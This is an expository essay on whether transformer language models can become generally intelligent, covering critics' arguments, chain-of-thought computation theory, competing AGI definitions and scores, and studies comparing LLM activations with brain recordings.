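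It is hard to tell whether an LLM copied a concept or originated it, because either can produce the same sentence. Developers train LLMs on so much text that outsiders can rarely tell what a model has seen before. One test would be to train a model only on text from before a scientific discovery, with every hint of the answer removed, and see whether it could make the discovery itself. Repeated success would be strong evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view. A failure would be weaker evidence, since most scientists of the time failed too.

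In the meantime he relies on three signs he listed in 2025. One is weak performance on truly novel work. Demski agreed, and gave an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. An LLM could explain the subject to him like a good textbook, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly unfamiliar way. Demski had not yet tried this with reasoning models. Mathematics has since become one of the strongest subjects for LLMs. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on its mathematics benchmarks, though not on software engineering. Demski's example therefore no longer describes the best systems, although benchmarks can't show that a model originates ideas.

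Reports of AI doing research are more relevant, but they are hard to assess. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several cases in which AI contributed to difficult optimisation problems, alone or with human help. These include results from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses LLMs to propose programs and keeps the ones that score well, and improvements in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR warns that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes. AlphaEvolve is especially relevant to Benson-Tilsen's argument because it combines an LLM with the sort of search and feedback that he credits with producing the brain. However, it only works where results can be scored, and nobody has a good way to score whether an idea will help build a mind.

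His second sign is poor sample efficiency. The BabyLM results that Demski cited weaken the claim that transformers must be wasteful with data, but those models reached only about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model that fell far short of a competent adult. A transformer that reached adult competence on an adult's lifetime of experience would remove this sign. Byrnes distrusts the measure because people often do things that nobody has done before, and it isn't clear what sample efficiency means when there are no samples.

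The third sign is that LLMs generalise differently from people. Benson-Tilsen expects that a person who knew everything an LLM knows could do far more with that knowledge, and in 2025 Demski agreed. The person would notice, for instance, that a method from one field solves a problem in another. Demski suspects that the gap is partly due to training, which teaches models to satisfy a request when they should admit that they are stuck. If so, better training should lead LLMs to regularly find connections between distant fields without a person pointing them out. If LLMs keep gaining knowledge but still rarely find such connections, Benson-Tilsen has the better explanation.

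### Mimicry and experience

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, objects to how LLMs learn. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation. He argued that an intelligent system has to learn what will happen if it acts, and that it can learn this only by acting and observing the result.

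Patel replied that an LLM can predict events if asked. Sutton answered that it will produce a prediction but won't be surprised when the prediction fails, because its weights stay the same. Patel pointed out that models do change course within a conversation, and may abandon one approach to a math problem halfway through and try another. Sutton didn't think that counted, because the next token is the model's own action rather than the world's response to it.

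He also thinks that intelligence requires a goal. A system that predicts text doesn't affect that text, so he doesn't consider accurate prediction a real goal. Without a goal, in his view, nothing the system says is right or wrong, so its training can't give it knowledge to build on. This is why he rejects the popular plan of starting with an LLM and then letting it learn from experience.

The objection is much stronger against a model that only predicts text than against one also trained on checkable problems. When Patel raised the gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but denied that this would carry over to the physical world. In mathematics a system works out the consequences of assumptions it already has, but it has to discover empirically how customers or machines behave. That distinction is reasonable, though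 programming already falls somewhere between the two, because a model can run a program, read the error if it crashes, and try again.

Patel also asked whether people don't learn by imitation. He said Arctic hunters could never work out from first principles how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called this kind of learning a thin layer on top of trial and error. Squirrels learn about their world without school, and he believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a human. Patel replied that no squirrel has been to the Moon, and that point is hard to dismiss. If culture is what allows people to do science, a machine that begins with the products of culture may have a head start on what other animals never achieved.

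Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that methods which build in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of computing power. Many developers read it as support for larger LLMs. Sutton told Patel that LLMs use enormous amounts of computation but also contain enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, much as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, surpassed an earlier program that had started from human games. He admitted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but said it has always turned out to be one, perhaps because researchers become attached to it.

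Sutton's own approach has a similar weakness to the one he criticises. When Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown the transfer that a general system would need, Sutton answered that nobody was seeing transfer anywhere. He argued that backpropagation and related methods find a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in them favours a solution that also works elsewhere. Training a network on something new often damages what it learned before. Where LLMs do generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting them. If he is right, neither the transformer nor the systems he prefers had shown this kind of transfer as of 2025, and his confidence in the systems he prefers rests on principle and on the history of the field.

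A direct comparison could test this dispute. One system would start from an LLM and the other from nothing, and both would keep learning from the same long experience of a practical task. Sutton's view implies that the system that started from nothing would eventually perform better. If the LLM's advantage lasted or grew with more experience, he would be wrong about the starting point, even if he was right about experience in other ways.

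Patel later summarised Sutton's position as the claim that no amount of scale will let an LLM learn on the job, so developers will need a new architecture. This is narrower than what Sutton said, and easier to defend. Sutton's reason is that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. No training set contains the habits of one client or the way one office works, but a person learns these on the job and remembers them. An LLM whose weights changed usefully over months of work, without losing older skills, would answer this narrower objection but not the complaint about goals.

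LeCun shares Sutton's belief that a machine needs a model of the world and can't get an adequate one from text, but he puts less weight on reward. The systems he proposes learn largely by observing, through video and other sensory data, and predict the outline of what comes next without filling in every detail. He would find it difficult to explain a robot that coped with unfamiliar objects as well as a young child does if the LLM controlling it had learned almost entirely from text.

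### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy (2025) wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* in response to the Sutton interview. He is an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and works within the LLM tradition that Sutton criticises. In another interview that month, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, he said he hesitates to take the brain as a model because evolution made brains, and developers aren't running anything like evolution. They train networks to imitate people, using what they have put on the internet, and he thinks the results are more like ghosts than animals.

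In October 2025, Karpathy said that LLMs had no continual learning, so a user couldn't tell one something and expect it to remember. He thought it would take about a decade to work through all their problems. Willison agreed that AI able to replace a human worker wasn't coming that year, but added that very good coding agents, which use software tools repeatedly until a task is done, had already arrived. Karpathy's estimate would look too long if LLMs could permanently learn from what users tell them within two or three years. Notes that software saves and pastes back into the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the network itself would have learned nothing.

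Karpathy's contrast is about where LLMs come from and doesn't limit what they can become. The end of his essay, which lnebres quotes in *Speaking with ghosts*, leaves two possibilities open. Developers may gradually tune their ghosts to be more like animals, in which case the two would differ mainly in where they started. Or the ghosts may become even less like animals and still change the world. He suggests that ghosts might be to animals what planes are to birds.

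Byrnes and Sutton tend to claim both that the transformer is unlike the brain and that it can't become general. Comparing planes with birds shows that these are separate claims. A plane is a different kind of thing from a bird, but it still flies. It can't land on a twig or feed itself, but it can carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean. Whether to call it a narrow or a general flying machine depends on which of these tasks one thinks flight is for.

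## The case that no clear line between narrow and general exists yet

Cooks can usually tell what an appliance is good for from the way it heats. A microwave oven sends radio waves into food, where water absorbs them. Moist food can't get much hotter than 100°C, the boiling point of water, and the air around it stays cooler. A surface has to reach about 140°C to brown quickly, so a steak comes out of the microwave cooked but grey. The radiant heat from a grill dries the surface and browns it.

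The line between these tools is clear because the limit follows from a known mechanism and more power doesn't remove it. A microwave with twice the power cooks the steak sooner, but the steak is still grey, and people can know this without trying every recipe.

On the third view of the transformer, nobody yet knows enough to sort AI designs into narrow and general ones. People who hold this view don't have to believe that the transformer is either.

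### What one pass can compute

Engineers can write out every multiplication a transformer performs, and that arithmetic alone implies a limit. They know much less about the procedures that training puts into the weights, as the conflicting findings on factual recall show.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time. A longer text adds parallel work but doesn't lengthen the chain of steps that depend on one another. Some problems seem to need a chain that grows with the input. One example is working out from a list of one-way streets whether a driver can get from the station to the harbour. The natural method is to mark every junction the driver can reach in one move, then every junction one move further on, and so on. A larger town needs more rounds of marking, but the number of layers stays the same.

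Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that transformers can be compared to circuits because attention layers behave like a circuit's parallel stages. The important class of problems is called TC⁰. Circuits for these problems have the same number of layers however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

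*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier results showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with the best possible weights. If standard but unproven conjectures hold, the street problem and solving systems of linear equations both lie outside TC⁰.

The limit also applies to the softmax attention that real models use, not only to simplified versions of it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a result that, for any softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers, a function in TC⁰ matches its output with an exponentially small error.

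Whether extra computation helps depends on where engineers add it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) compares wider networks, which do more work in each layer, with deeper ones, which have more layers. To overcome the limit through width alone, a network would probably have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length, which is impractical. Adding layers requires far less growth, since a network could solve the street problem by gaining a few layers each time the input doubled in length.

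So a single pass through a fixed number of layers looks a lot like the microwave. But the theory is about inputs that grow without limit, and we can't use it to work out how large a town a particular model could handle. A network with many layers might handle every map anyone actually gives it.

### Writing the steps down

Developers got round the limit by letting the model write text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each pass still has the same number of layers, but the model can read what it wrote in earlier passes, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text. In the street problem, the model can list the junctions it has reached and refer back to the list, as a person would with pencil and paper.

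Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the computational power a chain of thought adds to a transformer depends on how the chain's length grows with the length of the input.

| Length of the chain of thought | Rough length for an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithm of the input length | 10 | At most slightly more, and still not the street problem |
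| Input length | 1,000 | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve |
| Square of the input length | 1,000,000 | The street problem, among others |
| Any fixed power of the input length | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length |

The proof shows how to build a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes stands for one step of the machine. The transformer uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current position on the tape. If the transformer writes t tokens on an input of length n, it can do at least what a Turing machine does in t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove an upper bound, which is that a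 Turing machine needs at most roughly t² + n² steps to do what such a transformer does.

These results depend on an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers between layers. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. A million passes through a large model may also cost too much. Reasoning models are better evidence that the method works in practice, because developers train them to write long chains of thought and their results in mathematics improved greatly.

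The limit on a single pass was therefore real and followed from the mechanism, but using the transformer differently got around it. Similarly, some microwave pizzas come on a metal-coated film that absorbs the waves and gets hot enough to brown the crust. The oven hasn't changed, but a cook who knew only how it heats water would have said it couldn't brown a crust.

A single pass through a transformer couldn't follow long chains of reasoning, but a system that runs the network thousands of times can. A forecaster in 2020 who knew about the single-pass limit could easily have made the cook's mistake and concluded that transformers would never follow such chains.

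The lack of continual learning is harder to classify. An LLM's weights stay fixed because developers stop training it, and nothing in the attention formula requires them to stop. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the weights in response to experience. Nobody has derived from the transformer's mechanism whether this will work. If it does, the lack of continual learning is another limit on how people use transformers. If every such attempt destroys older skills, as Sutton might expect, the cause will look more like the transformer's design or the way developers train it.

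The same is true of the larger weaknesses that critics describe. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen infer that the transformer is missing something from comparisons with people and from its failures. They may be right, but they have no measurable threshold, like the boiling point of water, to separate narrow from general. Supporters also can't prove that transformers are general by comparing them to Turing machines, which can run any program. A home computer from the 1980s could do that too, given enough memory and time, and nobody thought that made it intelligent.

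### Where the tool ends

The line between a microwave and a grill stays clear even in an oven that combines them, because an engineer can open the case and point to the part that does each job. But when AI companies connect LLMs to calculators, search engines and files of saved notes, it is less obvious how much each part contributes to what the system can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength makes up for a weakness. A model with no lasting memory can seem to have one if software puts weeks of notes into the prompt. A model that misremembers facts can search for them. The researchers think these workarounds can make a system look more general than it is and so distort forecasts of AGI. They expect long prompts, which take a lot of computation, to fail as a substitute for memory on tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

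People rely on notes and calculators too, and few would say that a mathematician lacks an ability because she needs paper to use it. If a chain of thought counts as part of a model's own reasoning, then a file of notes that the model writes and consults probably should too.

A more useful question is who has to act when the job changes. If the owner of a combined oven wants to make ice cream, somebody has to build another machine, whereas a cook can buy an ice cream maker and learn to use it. An LLM is closer to the oven if engineers have to connect a new tool for every new kind of work, and closer to the cook if it identifies a missing capability, writes a program to provide it and keeps using that program. The difference is a matter of degree, because a system may manage without help in some jobs and not in others.

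### Two definitions of intelligence

No mechanism marks the boundary, and existing definitions of AGI don't agree on one either. A system can meet one definition while falling far short of another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions by two criteria. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the definition covers all tasks, all important tasks, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do. Together, these criteria allow eight combinations.

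Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered the most mathematical definition in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and μ is an environment that a computer program could produce, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the system can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum covers all such environments, and the first factor gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and at 20 bits the weight falls to about one in a million.

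A chess engine would get some credit for chess and similar games but little for anything else, while a person would score in many more environments. The formula gives every system a number, and no number marks the start of general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's definition also isn't a practical test. No procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, and the length of a program depends on the programming language, so two researchers could rank the same systems differently. The weights also shrink so fast as programs get longer that a complex task like managing a restaurant would count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter wrote that the definition needed more work before anyone could base a test on it.

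Goldfeder and colleagues reject it for a different reason. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem, and conclude that a finite system can't perform well in all computable environments. But a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The theorem also treats all problems as equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight.

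In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills over some range of tasks, taking into account the knowledge it started with, how much experience it had and how far the tests differ from that experience. Suppose two systems play a new board game equally well, but one learned it in 20 games and the other in 20 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. A chess engine can be extremely skilled and have almost no intelligence of this kind.

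This definition captures much of what Byrnes finds missing, but it is hard to apply to an LLM. If the training text counts as experience, the model learns inefficiently, because it needed an enormous amount of text. But training could also be treated as the model's starting point, comparable to what evolution gave the brain. Only what the model learns afterwards would then count as experience, and it can sometimes pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The same model could therefore seem inefficient or efficient, depending on what counts as experience. The definition also requires choosing a range of tasks, and Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

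Other researchers divide the scale into grades. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes one set from Google DeepMind. A system that outperforms 50% of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks is a "competent AGI", one that outperforms 90% is an "expert AGI", and one that outperforms everyone is superintelligent. In their 2025 update, the researchers placed current systems at a lower grade, "emerging AGI". These grades are useful for reporting progress, but the cutoffs are a matter of choice, since nothing special happens to a system when it passes the 50th percentile.

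A concept can be useful without an exact boundary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that people can tell without one that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't, however well they calculate. That is fair, and it means the third view has to show more than that the boundary is vague. But an LLM is neither as narrow as a calculator nor as plainly general as a person, so these clear cases don't settle whether it is narrow or general.

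### Ten abilities and one number

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the most detailed score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Notably, the group that agreed on this definition includes both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marcus, the critic of LLMs. To measure AGI, they use a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. They take ten broad abilities from this theory, each worth 10% of the total score.

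| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

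GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but zero for storing memories. The memory tests include recalling the gist of a story and remembering a user's preferences over time. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the totals are out of date, but they still illustrate how the score works. The score deliberately covers only mental abilities and leaves out movement and touch.

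The total depends on how one combines the ten results. Suppose system A scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while system B scores 60 on all ten. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 81 for A and 60 for B. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 for A and 60 for B. A therefore ranks as more general under the arithmetic mean, but B does under the geometric mean.

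Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice because it lets a strength make up for a missing ability. He treats both means as members of one family:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores and n is how many there are. With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, so the weakest ability determines how general the system is rated. Fourati suggests averaging the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

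His case for penalising gaps is reasonable, since reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point by comparing intelligence to an engine, which one bad part can hold back. But a tiny change in one score can reverse the ranking by geometric mean. If system A scored 2 on its tenth ability instead of 0, its geometric mean would pass B's 60. With the harmonic mean, A would need a score above 15 to pass B. It seems wrong that an almost useless memory should lift a system from last place to first.

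Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although it is strictly 0 because the model scored 0 for storing memories. He replaced that zero with a millionth of full marks. If he had used a thousandth, the result would have been about 31%. No memory test is accurate enough to tell a millionth from a thousandth, so the reported figure depends more on his choice than on the model.

Fourati adds that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. This is weak support because the two percentages are on different scales.

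Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed gets nine points towards AGI even if it can't remember anything from one session to the next. He thinks a flat checklist is the wrong model of intelligence and also criticises testing each system only once. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and warn that a system could score 90% overall while having a kind of amnesia. They advise reporting the ten results alongside the total.

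Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a profile of abilities. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, each to be measured with tasks that developers haven't seen. A profile shows forecasters which abilities are missing and avoids the argument over how to average and weight the scores. However, it doesn't sort systems into narrow and general, because it has no rule for how much weakness a general system may have.

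### Generality as all-or-nothing

Some writers on AI reject the idea that generality comes in degrees. They think that some learning systems acquire a procedure for forming new concepts about any subject and reasoning with them, and that a system either has this procedure or doesn't. A system without it might have thousands of skills and still be unable to understand anything sufficiently new. On this view, adding skills doesn't bring a system closer to generality, and a score of 57% is misleading because the system still isn't general.

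Their main evidence is that human understanding has spread far beyond anything the brain evolved for, which resembles Byrnes's point about science and rockets. If the brain were only a large collection of special abilities, parts of reality would probably be permanently beyond it, and these writers doubt that any are. They compare AI to liquid helium, which cools gradually but loses its viscosity abruptly below a certain temperature. An AI that handles most of a job still needs somebody to deal with the exceptions, until one day it can deal with them itself.

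Computer science has a sharp threshold between machines that can imitate every other computer, given unlimited time and memory, and machines that can't. The results on chain of thought suggest that a transformer can cross this threshold by writing enough steps. But home computers crossed it too, so if general intelligence is all-or-nothing, its threshold must be somewhere else, and nobody has found it.

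Critics also argue that calculators and chess engines don't discover new physics because they have too little memory or don't learn, so there is no need to suppose that they also lack a special property called generality. The breadth of human knowledge may also owe more to culture, as in Patel's reply to Sutton, than to any sudden change in the brain's design.

The abruptness may also depend on what people measure. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will finish the whole job without one about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. To an employer, the improved AI might look like a new kind of machine, although its accuracy on each step rose by only nine percentage points.

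The all-or-nothing view could still be true. A system that suddenly learned to form new concepts in many unrelated fields at once would be good evidence for it. The view would also be more persuasive if its supporters could say how to detect the procedure before it produced such results. Until then, they can't use the view to classify the transformer as narrow or general either.

### Whether people are general

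In December 2025, two prominent researchers disagreed in public about whether even the brain is general. LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

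Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but wrote that a system is general if its architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both the brain and AI foundation models, the large networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, to be approximate Turing machines. He found it remarkable that people invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

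Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered in February 2026. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, but argue that it wouldn't matter if it were, because people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see the problems they are unable to handle.

People can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks, but this proves less than it seems to. For example, there are 256 strings of eight binary digits, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible rules for giving each string a yes or no answer, a number with 78 digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so using one would mean looking up the answers in a list. A system can be bad at nearly all of them and still be good at everything that anyone would call a problem. The better argument for LeCun's side is that some tasks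 that have structure and matter to people are also beyond them, such as playing chess as well as a computer.

Hassabis's definition, by contrast, is too broad. A simple program could try every possible rule in order of length and keep the first that fits the data. Given unlimited time, memory and data, it could learn any computable rule, but it would be useless in practice. A person differs from that program in how much they can learn in a reasonable time, and Hassabis's phrase "given enough time" leaves that difference out.

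Even the chess example is unclear, because it depends on whether tools count. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. But people write those programs, and a person who may use them can play far better than Carlsen. If people may not use tools they built, it seems unfair to count an LLM's tools.

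Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at anything important they can do, and to do useful things they can't. They would judge a system by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. Speed is easier to measure than generality, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and this measure too gives a scale rather than a line between narrow and general.

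The dispute weakens the brain's use as an example of general intelligence less than LeCun's words suggest. Forecasters who speak of AGI usually mean a machine with roughly the range of human abilities, and the brain is an example of that whether or not "general" is the right word. The choice of definition matters more for the transformer. It is already general by Hassabis's definition, because its architecture can in principle learn anything computable. Yet Hassabis said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

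These statements are consistent, because one is about what a design could learn and the other is about what existing systems have learned. A forecaster who calls the transformer general because of what it could learn must also estimate how much time, memory and data it would need to learn the rest, and the definition doesn't help with that. Judgements about existing systems can also change over time. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini project, would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

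## How alike transformers and brains are when measured

Both sides of the dispute make claims about how closely the transformer resembles the brain. Researchers have measured some of the resemblance by comparing how the two represent language, how they learn, how much data they need and how much computation they use. But two systems that do the same task will resemble each other to some extent, whatever else they can do, so a measured similarity may be unrelated to what makes the brain's intelligence general.

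### Predicting brain activity from a language model

The standard method is the encoding study. People read or listen to a text while researchers record their brain activity, either with electrodes or with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers run the same text through a language model and save its activations, the numbers the network computes at a given layer. For each voxel they then fit a formula:

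predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values are the activations, and the w values are weights that researchers adjust until the predictions match the recordings as closely as possible. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, has 1,600 activations per token at each layer, while a dataset may contain only a few hundred sentences, so the formula could fit almost any recordings. To prevent this, researchers penalise large weights, a technique called ridge regression. They also test the formula on recordings they didn't use to fit it. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses is the model's brain score. Of the 25 recent studies that *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) covers, 22 use this method.

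*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) used brain scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. The researchers fitted the formula to nine stories and tested it on another. Because blood flow responds slowly, they matched each scan with the words heard roughly two to eight seconds earlier.

The most cited encoding study, by Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it accounted for all the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, and even untrained transformers did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took the results as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer's design might itself favour brain-like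 computation. If these results had held up, they would have strongly supported the view that brains and transformers are the same kind of thing.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, retested the claims on the same recordings. One problem was how the earlier team had divided the data. In one dataset, people read short passages a sentence at a time, and the team had assigned sentences at random to the fitting set or the test set, so a test sentence could come from the same passage as sentences in the fitting set. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to one sentence resembles the response to the next. To show how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained only information about which stretches of text were close together in time, and none about language.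 It predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, in all three datasets.

When they kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the fitting, this model's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero. They then tried a second simple model with only the position of the words or sentences in the text and the rate at which words arrived. For the passages, they added static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's success the two simple models could account for.

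| Recordings | Closeness in time (random split) | Position and word rate, plus word vectors for the passages (whole texts held out) |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, short passages, 10 people | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes, single sentences, 5 people | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| fMRI, stories, 5 people | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Position and word rate also accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) explains how an untrained network can carry this information. The arithmetic in its first layer gives every token's vector a slightly positive average, so when researchers add up the vectors in a sentence, the total grows with the number of words. The brain recordings also vary with sentence length, so the untrained network's totals can predict them.

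The other main results also disappeared. Among models that take context into account, better word predictors no longer had reliably higher brain scores. Transformers that read from left to right, as GPT models do, didn't consistently beat recurrent networks or transformers that read in both directions. So any likeness that remains between the models and these brain recordings doesn't seem to depend on attention.

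Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets. They reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found only one that split the recordings at random. Larger studies of long stories often find that models that predict words better have higher brain scores. In the single-sentence recordings, a formula based on position may also be capturing real language processing, because activity at many electrodes rises as the reader builds up the meaning.

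### What the match consists of

Other studies suggest a real match. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains listened to a 30-minute story, and larger transformers predicted the recorded brain activity better. Some of those models had the same training text, so more data can't explain the whole difference. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the timing of activity in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a match across languages even with whole scanning sessions kept out of the fitting, but casts doubt on whether the match shows a shared hierarchy of processing.

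Much of the match between models and brains seems to come from training data. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models on brain recordings from three languages and found that the match depended on which languages a model had trained on. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for brain responses that models failed to predict. Many involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Training GPT2-XL further on those subjects improved its predictions without changing its architecture. Similarly, *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that a model specialised in one mental domain better matches the brain regions associated with that domain.

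*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers an explanation that doesn't require the brain to work like an LLM. A network that learns to predict text discovers features of language that are useful for many purposes. The brain may use the same features whether or not it predicts words.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required models to do more than predict brain recordings, and all 146 final results failed. To pass, a model also had to beat controls such as its own activations shifted in time, reproduce the pattern of similarities between recordings, lose accuracy in the expected places when Jia removed a mechanism, and come reasonably close to the reliability of the recordings. In one dataset, recordings from one session passed the test of similarity patterns against recordings from another, so that test could detect a likeness. But only 35 of 414 basic comparisons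 had a positive correlation, which suggests that the processed data contained little for the stricter tests to detect. Jia doesn't present the result as a general verdict on language models.

LLMs and the brain's language areas probably represent some of the same features of text, which is evidence that they share a task. Static word vectors achieve a good part of the match with brain recordings, even though they can't hold a conversation. As *Linguistics and human brain* points out, most of the recordings also come from people who are only reading or listening. They therefore contain little about planning or solving unfamiliar problems.

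Comparisons of reasoning have a similar weakness. Across seven tasks, de Varda and colleagues found that the number of tokens a reasoning model wrote predicted how long people took to answer. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that this doesn't show that models and people reason alike. A harder sum takes longer both on paper and on an abacus, even though the procedures differ.

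### A workspace inside Claude

A July 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a similarity that may have more to do with generality. The study draws on global workspace theory, which says that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, outside awareness. At any moment, a little of the information from these processes enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it and combine their abilities for a new task. The theory identifies this sharing with conscious access, meaning that a person can report the information and reason with it.

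In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing each token, either immediately or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a direction for every token in the vocabulary. When the activations point strongly in one of these directions, the model is ready to produce that token, though it may never do so. Only a few directions are strongly active at once. The part of the activations that these few describe, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer.

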